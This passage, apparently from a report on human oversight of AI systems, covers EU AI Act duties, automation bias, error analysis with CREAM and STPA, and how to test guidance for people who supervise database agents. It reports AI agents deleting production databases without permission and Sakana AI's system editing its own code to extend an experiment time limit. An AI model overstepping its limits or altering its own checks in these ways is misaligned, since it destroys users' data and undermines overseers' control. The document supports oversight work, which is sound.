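The Act does prohibit some specific errors, but these prohibitions bind organisations. The clearest, in Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule names one act, and an inspector can easily check whether two people signed. But it has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The exception applies wherever the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

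Whether a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people work separately. Suppose each reviewer fails to notice 20% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If the second reviewer follows the first, the pair will miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. Adding a second person made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight experiment, but those pairs worked together.

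The European Commission's *Article 26*, on deployers, mixes several forms of guidance. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes closest to a job description. After a serious incident, they must follow a fixed procedure, immediately informing first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must report this and suspend its use.

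Article 26 also has some outright bans. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system has not been registered in the EU database as required. Police may not run biometric searches of recorded material without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on such a search.

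The first of these is an excellent prohibition, because a clerk can check the register in a minute. The last is much weaker, because it rules out having no human involved but not having an inattentive one. Laux reports the same criticism of an older EU data protection rule about "solely" automated decisions: an organisation can escape it by having someone rubber-stamp the result.

### Awareness of one bias

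Item (b) is unusual for a law because it names a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly does so. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, although overseers are probably subject to others, and the drafting history does little to explain why legislators chose it.

Laux and Ruschemeier see two practical problems with the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. First, the duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where motivation and the way the organisation runs the job help to cause it. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how much time the overseer has for each case. Second, to establish that someone over-relied on a system, a court needs to know what an unbiased person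 would have decided, and many of these decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness. They also want technical standards to refer to the current state of research.

That research offers modest support for warnings about commission errors, mainly from Skitka's experiment, and none for warnings about omission errors. The Act defines automation bias as over-relying on a system's output, so the definition excludes cases where the system produces no output, like the stalled import in the customer-database example. Perhaps by accident, the legislators warned overseers about commission errors, where a warning has shown some effect. They covered omission errors under item (a), as anomalies to detect, but didn't mention that people are bad at detecting them.

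### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. One of the reasons its preamble gives is the late arrival of technical standards. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, such as education or asylum;
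- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product;
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules start;
- no fixed date for other systems already on the market, which come under the rules only after a significant change in their design.

The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers under a separate requirement.

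A European standard on human oversight is being drafted. Providers who follow a standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act can presume that they meet the matching legal requirements, so the standard may influence practice more than the Act's own wording. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and training material for overseers. Other clauses cover how quickly people must react, what to do when live intervention is technically infeasible, and how a system should reach a safe state. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

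The draft covers automation bias in less than a page and the double check on biometric matches in about two. For those matches, one clause covers technically preventing unreviewed results and another covers keeping reviewers independent. If a system withholds the match until two people have entered their verdicts, nobody has to remember the ban. Yan's participants were also safest where software enforced their "never" rules.

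The clause on testing could matter more than the one on awareness. A provider can satisfy an awareness requirement with a paragraph in a manual, but a test could show that the paragraph had no effect. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and proper experiments, which are expensive when people oversee AI in so many settings.

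The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to its British notice, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Overseers will mostly encounter its contents through the manuals and training that providers produce. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has its own guideline on Article 14, and an international standard was at the draft stage in November 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*.

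### When good wording is not enough

Any instruction to an overseer assumes something about the system and the job. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists assumptions that often prove false. The table gives six of them with the EDPS's examples, and the last column adds what each one implies for guidance.

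| False assumption | Example | Implication for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, with fatal results | A limitation list leaves out whatever nobody foresaw |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | The Babylon symptom checker, used in a British health service, missed signs of heart attacks | A procedure that begins with a handover may never begin |
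| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions | "Use your own judgement" may come too late once the answer is on the screen |
| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Police in Durham frequently followed an algorithm's scores for the risk of reoffending | A ban on solely automated decisions misses the problem |
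| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 | No rule helps someone who cannot act on it |
| People and machines together do better than either alone | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes | Pilots need to know what a system does before they can overrule it |

The examples vary in quality. The exam advisers, for instance, weren't supervising the algorithm's individual decisions, and a single accident can't show how often an assumption fails. But the EDPS observes that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, and this bears directly on the choice between procedures and prohibitions.

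In the customer-database company, an employee who refuses a harmless deletion has to explain the delay, while one who approves a harmful deletion can say that the agent recommended it. A role statement leaves this imbalance in place and may make it worse by reminding people that they will be blamed. A prohibition removes it for the act it covers, because the employee can point to the rule. This is a real argument for bans, but the experiments could not test it because nobody's job depended on the answer.

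The EDPS also says that telling operators about a system's limits is not enough. It wants systems to include safeguards that stop them from operating beyond their intended function. Uber's arrangement lacked such a safeguard, because it had no working automatic brakes to back up the phone ban.

### Planning for overseers to fail

Ben Green doubts that better instructions could make human oversight work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. He argues that the policies are harmful as well as useless because they create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage.

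He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Under this scheme, an agency could not rely on a warning about automation bias until somebody had shown that the warning changed what overseers did.

Green's "unable" is too strong as a general claim. Most testers let the dangerous command through in Anthropic's test, but nearly all the Berlin students who had already seen the aid fail caught its last wrong diagnosis. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. They think an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Written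 guidance mainly supplies knowledge. The Uber operator had a brake pedal and knew the rule about phones, so she lacked self-control, the right intentions, or both.

Laux divides the causes of failure more simply, into lack of competence and bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit officials' power without waiting for them to abuse it. His six principles include collective decisions, periodical mandates and transparency. He also distinguishes people who can influence a decision while the organisation is making it from those who review it later. The customer-database company has only the first kind, an employee who approves requests. An overseer of the second kind, such as an auditor who read the logs each evening, might notice that no orders had arrived since noon.

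Neither Green nor Laux tested his remedy. Both wrote mainly about public bodies, although Laux thinks his principles could also help private companies. Employees and auditors would still need procedures or prohibitions under either proposal, but the proposals would change how much harm follows when those instructions fail.

### Watching agents at work

Agents are harder to oversee because they choose their own steps. Data & Society, an American research institute, has been studying a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes cases in which an agent seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference.

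The team sets repeatable tasks, lets the agents run without watching them continuously, and then reviews the outputs and logs. Its members are experts who wrote the tasks and had criteria for judging the results, so they are much better placed to check the work than an office worker reviewing an agent's spreadsheet. The fieldwork gives no error rates, so it can't show how often an agent's plausible answer hides a bad method, but it shows that checking only the finished result can be insufficient, even for experts.

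Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. A prohibition on approving certain requests covers only part of the monitoring. They also argue that being able to intervene helps little unless people first know enough about the system, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. A more reliable agent can even be harder to supervise, as Bainbridge's work on industrial plants would suggest.

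Their recommendations contain little about how to word instructions. They recommend that builders give users practical controls for constraining an agent in advance and make results easier to trace back to the work behind them. They also recommend that deployers provide time, training and authority, as well as access to records and independent review after an incident. An employer who reads the part about guidance but skips the part about time will probably end up with the skimmed checklist that Wiener warned about.

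### What companies tell the people in charge

Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which lets the system act on websites for its user. The announcement contrasts with Anthropic's 2025 security advice for Claude Code and with the rules Uber gave its test-car operators.

| Instruction or assurance | Company | Form |
|---|---|---|
| "you're always in control" | OpenAI | Role statement |
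| "you can easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks" | OpenAI | Permission |
| Users are responsible for reviewing code and commands for safety | Anthropic | Role statement |
| Review suggested commands before approving them | Anthropic | One-step procedure |
| Verify proposed changes to critical files | Anthropic | One-step procedure |
| Avoid passing untrusted content straight to the agent | Anthropic | Error-specific prohibition, mildly worded |
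| Keep your hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake | Uber | Procedure |
| Do not use a phone while operating the car | Uber | Error-specific prohibition, with dismissal as the penalty |

OpenAI's wording resembles the weakest instruction in Skitka's experiment, which told crews they *could* check the aid. The comparison is a little unfair, because the wording comes from a product launch, not a manual, and OpenAI also says the agent asks permission before "actions of consequence". Anthropic's advice to review commands is closer to Skitka's "must check" instruction, which worked only slightly better.

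Uber was the only one of the three to attach a penalty to a ban. The obvious reason is that its operators were employees. A software company can't dismiss a customer for approving a command without reading it, and a customer has little reason to obey a rule that slows the product down. Employers can dismiss staff who misuse these agents in this way. If trained operators of AI agents are going to work under prohibitions, their employers will probably have to write them.

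### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because even a perfect overseer would approve 97% of requests if three in every hundred were harmful. The rate doesn't show how many harmful requests users approved, which is why the test with a seeded command was much more informative.

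Other figures Anthropic published in early 2026 raise a different problem for prohibitions. New users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users appear to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although people who keep using a tool for that long may have been different from the start.

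A rule that begins "Do not approve" has no effect when approval is automatic. For users who rely on automatic approval, the prohibition would have to apply earlier, to the settings: "Do not turn on automatic approval while the agent can reach the live database." This is a good candidate for a prohibition because the employee makes the choice once, before the work starts, and can easily see whether the rule applies. It also requires no vigilance afterwards, which helps because people review requests less carefully after fifty of them.

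### Can fixed prohibitions keep up?

Babcock & Wilcox's reactors behaved much the same from year to year, and the regulator still needed several attempts to write a workable ban. An AI system's behaviour can change with every release. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in a model's effectiveness over time and shorter intervals between development and release among the conditions that make AI hard to oversee.

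In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on control theory to argue that setting limits in advance works for a known system with sufficient feedback, such as a fuel injector. If the context changes or the system's range of action is open, nobody can specify all the limits beforehand. Their argument is about limits on the machine, but it also applies to any rule for operators that depends on what the machine tends to get wrong.

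Suppose the agent in the customer-database company gets a new model every 13 weeks, and the company needs six weeks to notice a new kind of mistake, agree on a rule and tell everyone. The rule is then in force for seven of the 13 weeks (54%) before the next model arrives. After that, it may forbid something the agent now does well. Operators who keep seeing a ban block harmless requests will start to ignore it, just as the crew at Three Mile Island stopped treating the 130 °F limit as a warning. An outdated ban can therefore make operators somewhat less likely to follow the bans that still matter.

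Some prohibitions can stay fixed through many releases because they depend on the harm rather than on how a particular model behaves. One example is "Do not approve a deletion unless you have seen a backup on separate storage", since lost records stay lost whichever model deletes them. A rule such as "Do not let the agent choose between the live and test databases" is less durable because it addresses a weakness of one model. Uber's phone ban was durable because it concerned the operator, and watching television while supervising the car would have been no safer after a software update.

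Even a durable rule can miss a new way of causing the same harm. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Similarly, an agent that has always removed records with a delete command might, after an update, overwrite the table with an empty one, and an employee who had learned to look for the word "delete" would approve the change.

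The company could word the rule by its effect: "Do not approve anything that destroys records without a backup." This covers the overwritten table and any new way the next model might destroy records. But the employee has to work out what each command will do. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can do this for code changes in complex systems, because even the developers often don't understand the effects. A rule about effects stays useful longer than a rule about specific commands, but it takes more skill to apply, so trained operators ought to have an advantage here.

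Procedures can also go out of date. A step such as "find a backup on separate storage" will still apply after an update, but steps that depend on a particular screen or a known failure will not. Role statements rarely go out of date, mainly because they contain very little.

The AI Act deals with part of this by requiring instructions for use to describe the changes that the provider planned when the system was first assessed and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. Unplanned changes are harder to catch. The deployer has to monitor the system and report risks, but an individual overseer who sees one case at a time may not be able to tell that a new release has started making a new kind of mistake. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate live oversight from the work of people who study results across many cases, such as a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy.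 Someone who studies many cases is better placed to decide when a ban has stopped being useful, and each rule about a model's tendencies could expire at the next release unless that person renews it.

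## Choosing the errors to name and testing the guidance

A company that bans specific errors has to choose which ones to ban, and it has to keep revising the list if its AI system gets a new model every few months. It also needs to test whether the bans work, because a sensible rule can have no effect or make something else worse.

### Learning from incidents

Incident reports are the obvious place to start, and two from 2026 closely resemble the customer-database example. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) traces the PocketOS deletion to a mismatch in login credentials. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and deleted a storage volume instead of asking for help with the mismatch. TechSpot adds that the agent's access token had permissions broad enough to let it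 reach the live data from the staging environment.

In July, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported on a developer's Reddit post about an agent that wiped all 22 tables of a live website database. The agent had run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable database to empty first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. A rule against approving commands called "delete" would not have helped, because this command's name suggested only a comparison.

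Nobody had to approve the commands in either case, so neither shows a person misjudging a request. The reports therefore can't show how often employees would have approved the commands, or whether a rule would have changed that. A company's own log is more useful here, especially its records of approvals that someone later reversed and requests that one employee refused but another might have approved.

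### Predicting errors with CREAM

CREAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, is a method for finding errors that may not have happened yet. The analyst breaks a job into steps and considers how each could go wrong. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, a short guide to the method, lists eight kinds of error: timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed.

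Force and distance matter more for turning a valve than for approving a request, but some of the others apply directly. An employee could approve a change to the wrong database (object), approve a migration before the backup has finished (sequence), or leave an urgent request unanswered (timing). The analyst also looks for causes and rates nine working conditions, including the time available and how many goals the person must pursue at once.

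Sauer and colleagues wrote their six rules for trainee chemical operators by applying CREAM to errors from earlier cabin-air experiments. The rules improved diagnosis but came with more fatigue, so even rules based on a systematic choice of errors can have side effects.

There is little evidence on how well CREAM predicts errors. The guide cites one 1998 study by Hollnagel and two colleagues, which found a 68.6% match between predicted and actual errors. The method's probabilities are even less trustworthy. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) compared CREAM's quick and detailed versions across all 31,104 combinations of working conditions. The quick version gives a single range for the chance of failure, while the detailed version gives 13 probabilities for different kinds of failure. On average, about 70% of the detailed probabilities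 fell within the quick version's range, but all 13 did in fewer than 1% of combinations. A company can use CREAM to list possible errors, but it shouldn't rely on the method's numbers to decide which are most likely.

### Turning unsafe actions into rules with STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, leads more directly to rules. The analyst starts with the harm to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and lists the actions each controller can take. The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the employee who supervises the database agent.

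| Type of unsafe action | Example | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The employee ignores a request to restart the order import | "Answer every request to restart the import." |
| Taking the action | The employee approves a deletion that no backup would survive | "Do not approve a deletion that no backup would survive." |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The employee approves a migration before the backup has finished | "Do not approve a migration until the backup has finished." |
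| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The employee leaves automatic approval on after a task ends | "Turn off automatic approval when the task ends." |

Only some unsafe actions are naturally written as prohibitions. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. Failing to brake on landing leads to a "must" rule, braking during a normal takeoff to a "must not" rule, and braking too late to a "must" rule with a deadline. A company that kept only the "must not" rules would lose most of the rules against omission errors.

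According to the handbook, the four types are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook an action or a situation in which an action is dangerous. STPA also deliberately assumes the worst case, so it produces a long list without showing which errors are likely. Analysts can shorten the work by starting where operators have the most trouble. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, found that unsafe actions by human supervisors were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The database company would therefore start with shift changes and outages.

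### Two rules for the database

In STPA, the description of an unsafe action must include the actual conditions that make it dangerous, regardless of what the operator believes. "Do not approve a deletion that no backup would survive" meets this requirement, but the employee can't tell from an ordinary backup notice whether the backup would survive the deletion.

The next step in STPA is to work out why someone would take the unsafe action. One common reason is that the person gets no information about the danger, or gets misleading information. In this case the screen shows that a backup exists but not where it is. The company should therefore add the location to each request and write a rule that refers to it:

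"Do not approve a command that removes or overwrites records unless the request shows a backup on separate storage."

The second rule comes from the July incident. The unsafe action is approving a command that can empty a database when the command points to the live one. The employee can see the address in the request, so the rule can refer to that:

"Do not approve a command that can empty or restructure a database if it contains the live database's address, except during a planned release."

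An experienced database administrator may know that a command for comparing structures can also empty a database. An office worker almost certainly won't, so the software would have to mark such commands for untrained staff. Before adopting either rule, the company should also check whether it can make the error impossible. For example, an agent without the password for the live database can't empty it, even if someone approves its requests carelessly.

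### The missing trial

The best test of these rules would have working database administrators supervise an AI agent on a realistic copy of a company's system. Researchers would give them all the same basic training, then randomly assign each one to receive no added guidance, a procedure, a set of prohibitions, or both.

The procedure and the prohibitions have to cover the same errors. If the prohibitions mention separate storage and the procedure includes only "find a backup", the prohibition group could do better because it had better information, and researchers could not tell from the trial whether the form of guidance mattered. The groups also need equal practice time. Administrators without added guidance should spend that time practising ordinary approvals, with as much feedback from instructors as the other groups, to avoid the imbalance in the cabin-air experiment.

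Each administrator would handle 120 requests, 12 of them harmful. Six of the harmful requests would involve errors that the prohibitions name and the procedure covers. Neither the prohibitions nor the procedure would cover the other six, such as an update that changes every price. Each administrator would also face six silent failures, such as a stalled import, that produce no request. In one further case, the safe action would break a prohibition. For example, corrupted records might be adding false charges to customers' bills, and deleting them immediately would do less harm than waiting for a backup.

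*Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes some useful precautions from experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The researchers did not tell the crews which emergencies to expect and asked them not to discuss the events with other operators. They also varied the order of most emergencies, so that tiredness and practice would not always affect the same one. Running the experiments during scheduled training made it easier to recruit licensed operators but gave the researchers less control over the conditions.

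The trial would measure more than the number of harmful requests that people approve:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Commission errors | Harmful requests approved, with named and unnamed errors counted separately |
| Omission errors | Silent failures missed, and the time taken to notice the others |
| Needless interventions | Harmless requests refused, and the amount of work this stopped |
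| Speed | Time per request, and requests still waiting at the end |
| Secondary tasks | Colleagues' messages left unanswered and log entries missed |
| Retention | The same measurements two months later |

Needless interventions should be measured by size, because pausing an agent for a minute is much less disruptive than shutting it down for a day. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a score for power-grid operators that adds up the changes an operator makes to the grid. A second score records how far equipment is outside its limits. At the time, they had tried the method on only one person, but the same idea could work for databases.

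Measuring people's speed and confidence is a poor substitute for counting their errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that uses a computer. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

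The researchers should analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who skimmed the procedure. Leaving those people out would show how well the procedure works for conscientious staff, but the company needs to know how well it works for all staff. The later test should use new failures, and some administrators should take only that test. Otherwise, people who remember a failure from the first test might appear to have remembered the guidance.

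This design would test three of the five predictions about procedures and prohibitions. To test whether prohibitions suit trained operators better, the researchers would also need groups of untrained office workers. To test whether the words "do not" make the error more likely, they could reword the prohibitions positively for half of the people who receive them, and add a period of heavy workload.

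### Better detection or more suspicion

If administrators given prohibitions refuse more harmful requests, they may have become better at recognising harm, or they may be refusing more requests of every kind. A test can distinguish these only if it also counts the harmless requests they refuse. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best single system found 71, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that objected to nearly every sentence might have scored higher.

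Signal detection theory, which DeGuzman and Donmez used to analyse drivers' takeovers, separates the two explanations. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a person refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for checking AI work:

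- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A person who refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A positive bias means the person is reluctant to refuse, and a negative bias means they refuse readily. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

| Group | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
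|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Better at detecting harm | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The suspicious group and the third group catch the same share of harmful requests, but the suspicious group refuses about 36 of the trial's 108 harmless requests, while the third group refuses about 11. The suspicious group is no better than the group without guidance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

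Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two imaginary forensic analysts whose AI tools lead them to identical results, even though one analyst requires more evidence than the other before identifying a suspect.

With only six harmful requests of each kind, many administrators will catch all or none of them, and *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. Scores for individuals will still be rough, so comparisons between groups are more reliable.

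Extra suspicion may be worth its cost. If we ignore the benefits of correct decisions and count only the costs of mistakes, the best threshold for refusing is:

(harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of approving a harmful request)

Suppose a needless refusal wastes ten minutes and a harmful approval loses 30 hours, the length of the PocketOS outage. If one request in 100 is harmful, the threshold is 99 × 10 ÷ 1,800, or 0.55. The employee should then refuse even some requests whose signs are slightly more likely to appear in a harmless request than in a harmful one. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 5.5, so the employee should refuse only when the signs are at least 5.5 times as likely to appear in a harmful request as in a harmless one.

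The best bias also depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate, and people should accept advice more readily when the AI is more accurate. The trial should therefore report sensitivity and bias separately, so a company can decide how many needless refusals it will tolerate.

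Operators may show low sensitivity because the system gave them no sign of a problem. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, distinguish the availability of such signs from the overseer's ability to detect them. If all four groups miss the same seeded failure, the researchers should first check whether the screen showed any sign of it.

### How many operators the trial needs

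Skitka's student experiment provides rough figures for planning: an average of 3.31 commission errors with an order to check, and 2.59 with an explanation added. The standard deviation for the two groups combined was about 1.93. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.93² ÷ (3.31 − 2.59)² ≈ 113

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If each administrator counts as a crew, the four groups would need 452 people.

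Krois and Haas describe simulator experiments with 16 and 20 crews. A trial with ten crews in each of two groups would have about one chance in eight of detecting the difference. Testing guidance this way in nuclear control rooms would require many plants to pool their results. A trial with people who supervise AI agents is more practical because they often work alone and can take part from their desks. Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers for its experiment with a dangerous command.

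The four-group design requires fewer people if neither form of guidance changes the effect of the other. Researchers can then compare everyone who received prohibitions with everyone who didn't, and 57 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.72 errors. Comparing prohibitions directly with procedures still requires 113 people per group, and testing whether one form changes the effect of the other by 0.72 errors requires about 226 per group.

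Testing everyone before they receive the guidance could further reduce the number of people needed. If scores on the first test had a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, a direct comparison would need about 58 people per group. But everyone would then have experienced some failures. That experience helped the Berlin students more than a warning did, and it could hide the effect of the guidance.

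All these figures are based on data from students who used a joystick and checked gauges. A small pilot study with administrators would give a better estimate of how much their scores vary. The researchers should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. If they treat three comparisons as equally important and tighten the significance level to allow for this, they need about 151 people per group instead of 113.

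### What thirty successes prove

A company may only want to know whether its current guidance is good enough. Suppose it plants 30 failures as a test and employees catch every one. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of catching all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The miss rate is therefore probably below 10%, but the test can't show that it is close to zero.

| Failures caught in a row, with no misses | Miss rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
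|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss among the 30 would raise the upper limit to about 15%. These calculations also assume that the failures are independent and typical. We would learn little about bulk overwrites from thirty versions of the same deletion without a backup, or about other employees from thirty successes by one careful employee. A small test would still usually expose a serious problem. If people approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve about 26 of the 30.

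Measuring how close people came to failing gives more information than counting misses. The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data* (2014) recommends this for human reliability analysis (HRA) because trained nuclear crews rarely fail. Researchers define in advance the point at which a crew has failed, then measure how much of the margin each crew uses. Suppose the company can recover missing orders only within six hours of an import stalling. An employee who notices after five hours has succeeded but used 83% of the available time, while one who notices after half an hour has used 8%.

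### How other industries test guidance

Nuclear regulators expect plants to test a new control room as a complete system. Under the NRC's review guidelines, designers first set criteria for acceptable performance, and working crews then use the final displays and procedures in a realistic simulator. The tests cover normal work, equipment failures and emergencies. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required plants to validate their new emergency procedures. Plants could do this through desk reviews, walk-throughs and simulator exercises.

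This kind of testing can reveal a step that crews can't carry out or a display that misleads them. It doesn't show whether another form of guidance would work better, because crews normally test only one design. It can also leave faults in place, such as the misworded step that one crew in the study by Roth and colleagues had to ignore.

Makers of medical devices carry out similar tests. In guidance issued in 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users, such as nurses and patients. The participants use the final version of the device, with its real instructions, to perform the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm. If users will normally receive training, the participants receive it too, but some time should pass before the test so that they can forget part of it. Afterwards, the testers ask participants why they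 made each mistake.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to prove that rare ones are absent. If 5% of users make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 54%. If none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. The interviews partly make up for this, since one person's explanation can reveal a confusing label that would mislead many others. The FDA also prefers manufacturers to fix a hazard by changing the device where they can, before relying on instructions or training.

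Airports test baggage screeners during live work using threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The software then displays a message saying that the object the screener reported was artificial, or that the screener missed one. Each screener sees few of these images in a shift, so supervisors need to combine results over a long period to judge one person's performance.

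Seeding can change the performance it measures. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that this happened mainly because people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Screeners who regularly see artificial weapons may therefore be more willing to report real ones, which is a good reason to continue the practice. Every group would probably also perform better in the database trial, where 10% of requests are harmful, than at work.

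Inserted images also test only one part of the job. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got banned items past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests involved body scanners and pat-downs as well as X-rays, so they did not measure how well screeners read images. A database company that tests its supervisors only with planted approval requests could likewise miss problems elsewhere, such as a stalled import that nobody notices.

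### Seeding failures in live work

The database company could copy the airport method by occasionally adding a harmful request to the real ones. The main technical requirement is that approving this request must have no effect, so the software should generate the request itself and stop the command before it reaches any database. To simulate a silent failure, the company could stall an import of invented orders while real orders continue to arrive.

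A harmless request can still waste time or distract someone from a real problem, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the employee approves or refuses the request, before anyone spends an hour investigating it. The company should also suspend seeding during outages. Employees may take less care with an alarming request if they suspect it is a test, so refusing a seeded request should require the same response as refusing a real one.

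The company should tell employees that it seeds failures, but not when. Secret testing may give a more natural result the first time, but employees will feel tricked when they find out, and they may then hide mistakes the company needs to know about. Telling them could make them more vigilant, in which case the measured miss rate will apply only while seeding continues. That is acceptable if the company intends to keep seeding.

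The content of a test can also cause harm. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake email that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. A database company doesn't need to involve anyone's pay or personal life, because a deletion without a backup is already a realistic test.

Punishing people for individual misses would be unfair, because a few misses are weak evidence of how well someone performs. An employee who misses two of five seeded failures may have had bad luck or a busy week. The company would learn more by combining everyone's results and asking what people saw when they made the decision. If half of them overlooked the location of the backup, the company should change the screen before it blames anyone. A research trial needs stricter safeguards, with consent beforehand, the ability to withdraw, and a full explanation afterwards.

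### Testing again after an update

An update can make earlier test results obsolete even if the guidance stays the same. A new model may make different mistakes, write more convincing explanations for its requests, or ask for approval so rarely that employees stop paying attention. Changes to the screen or the agent's permissions can matter just as much.

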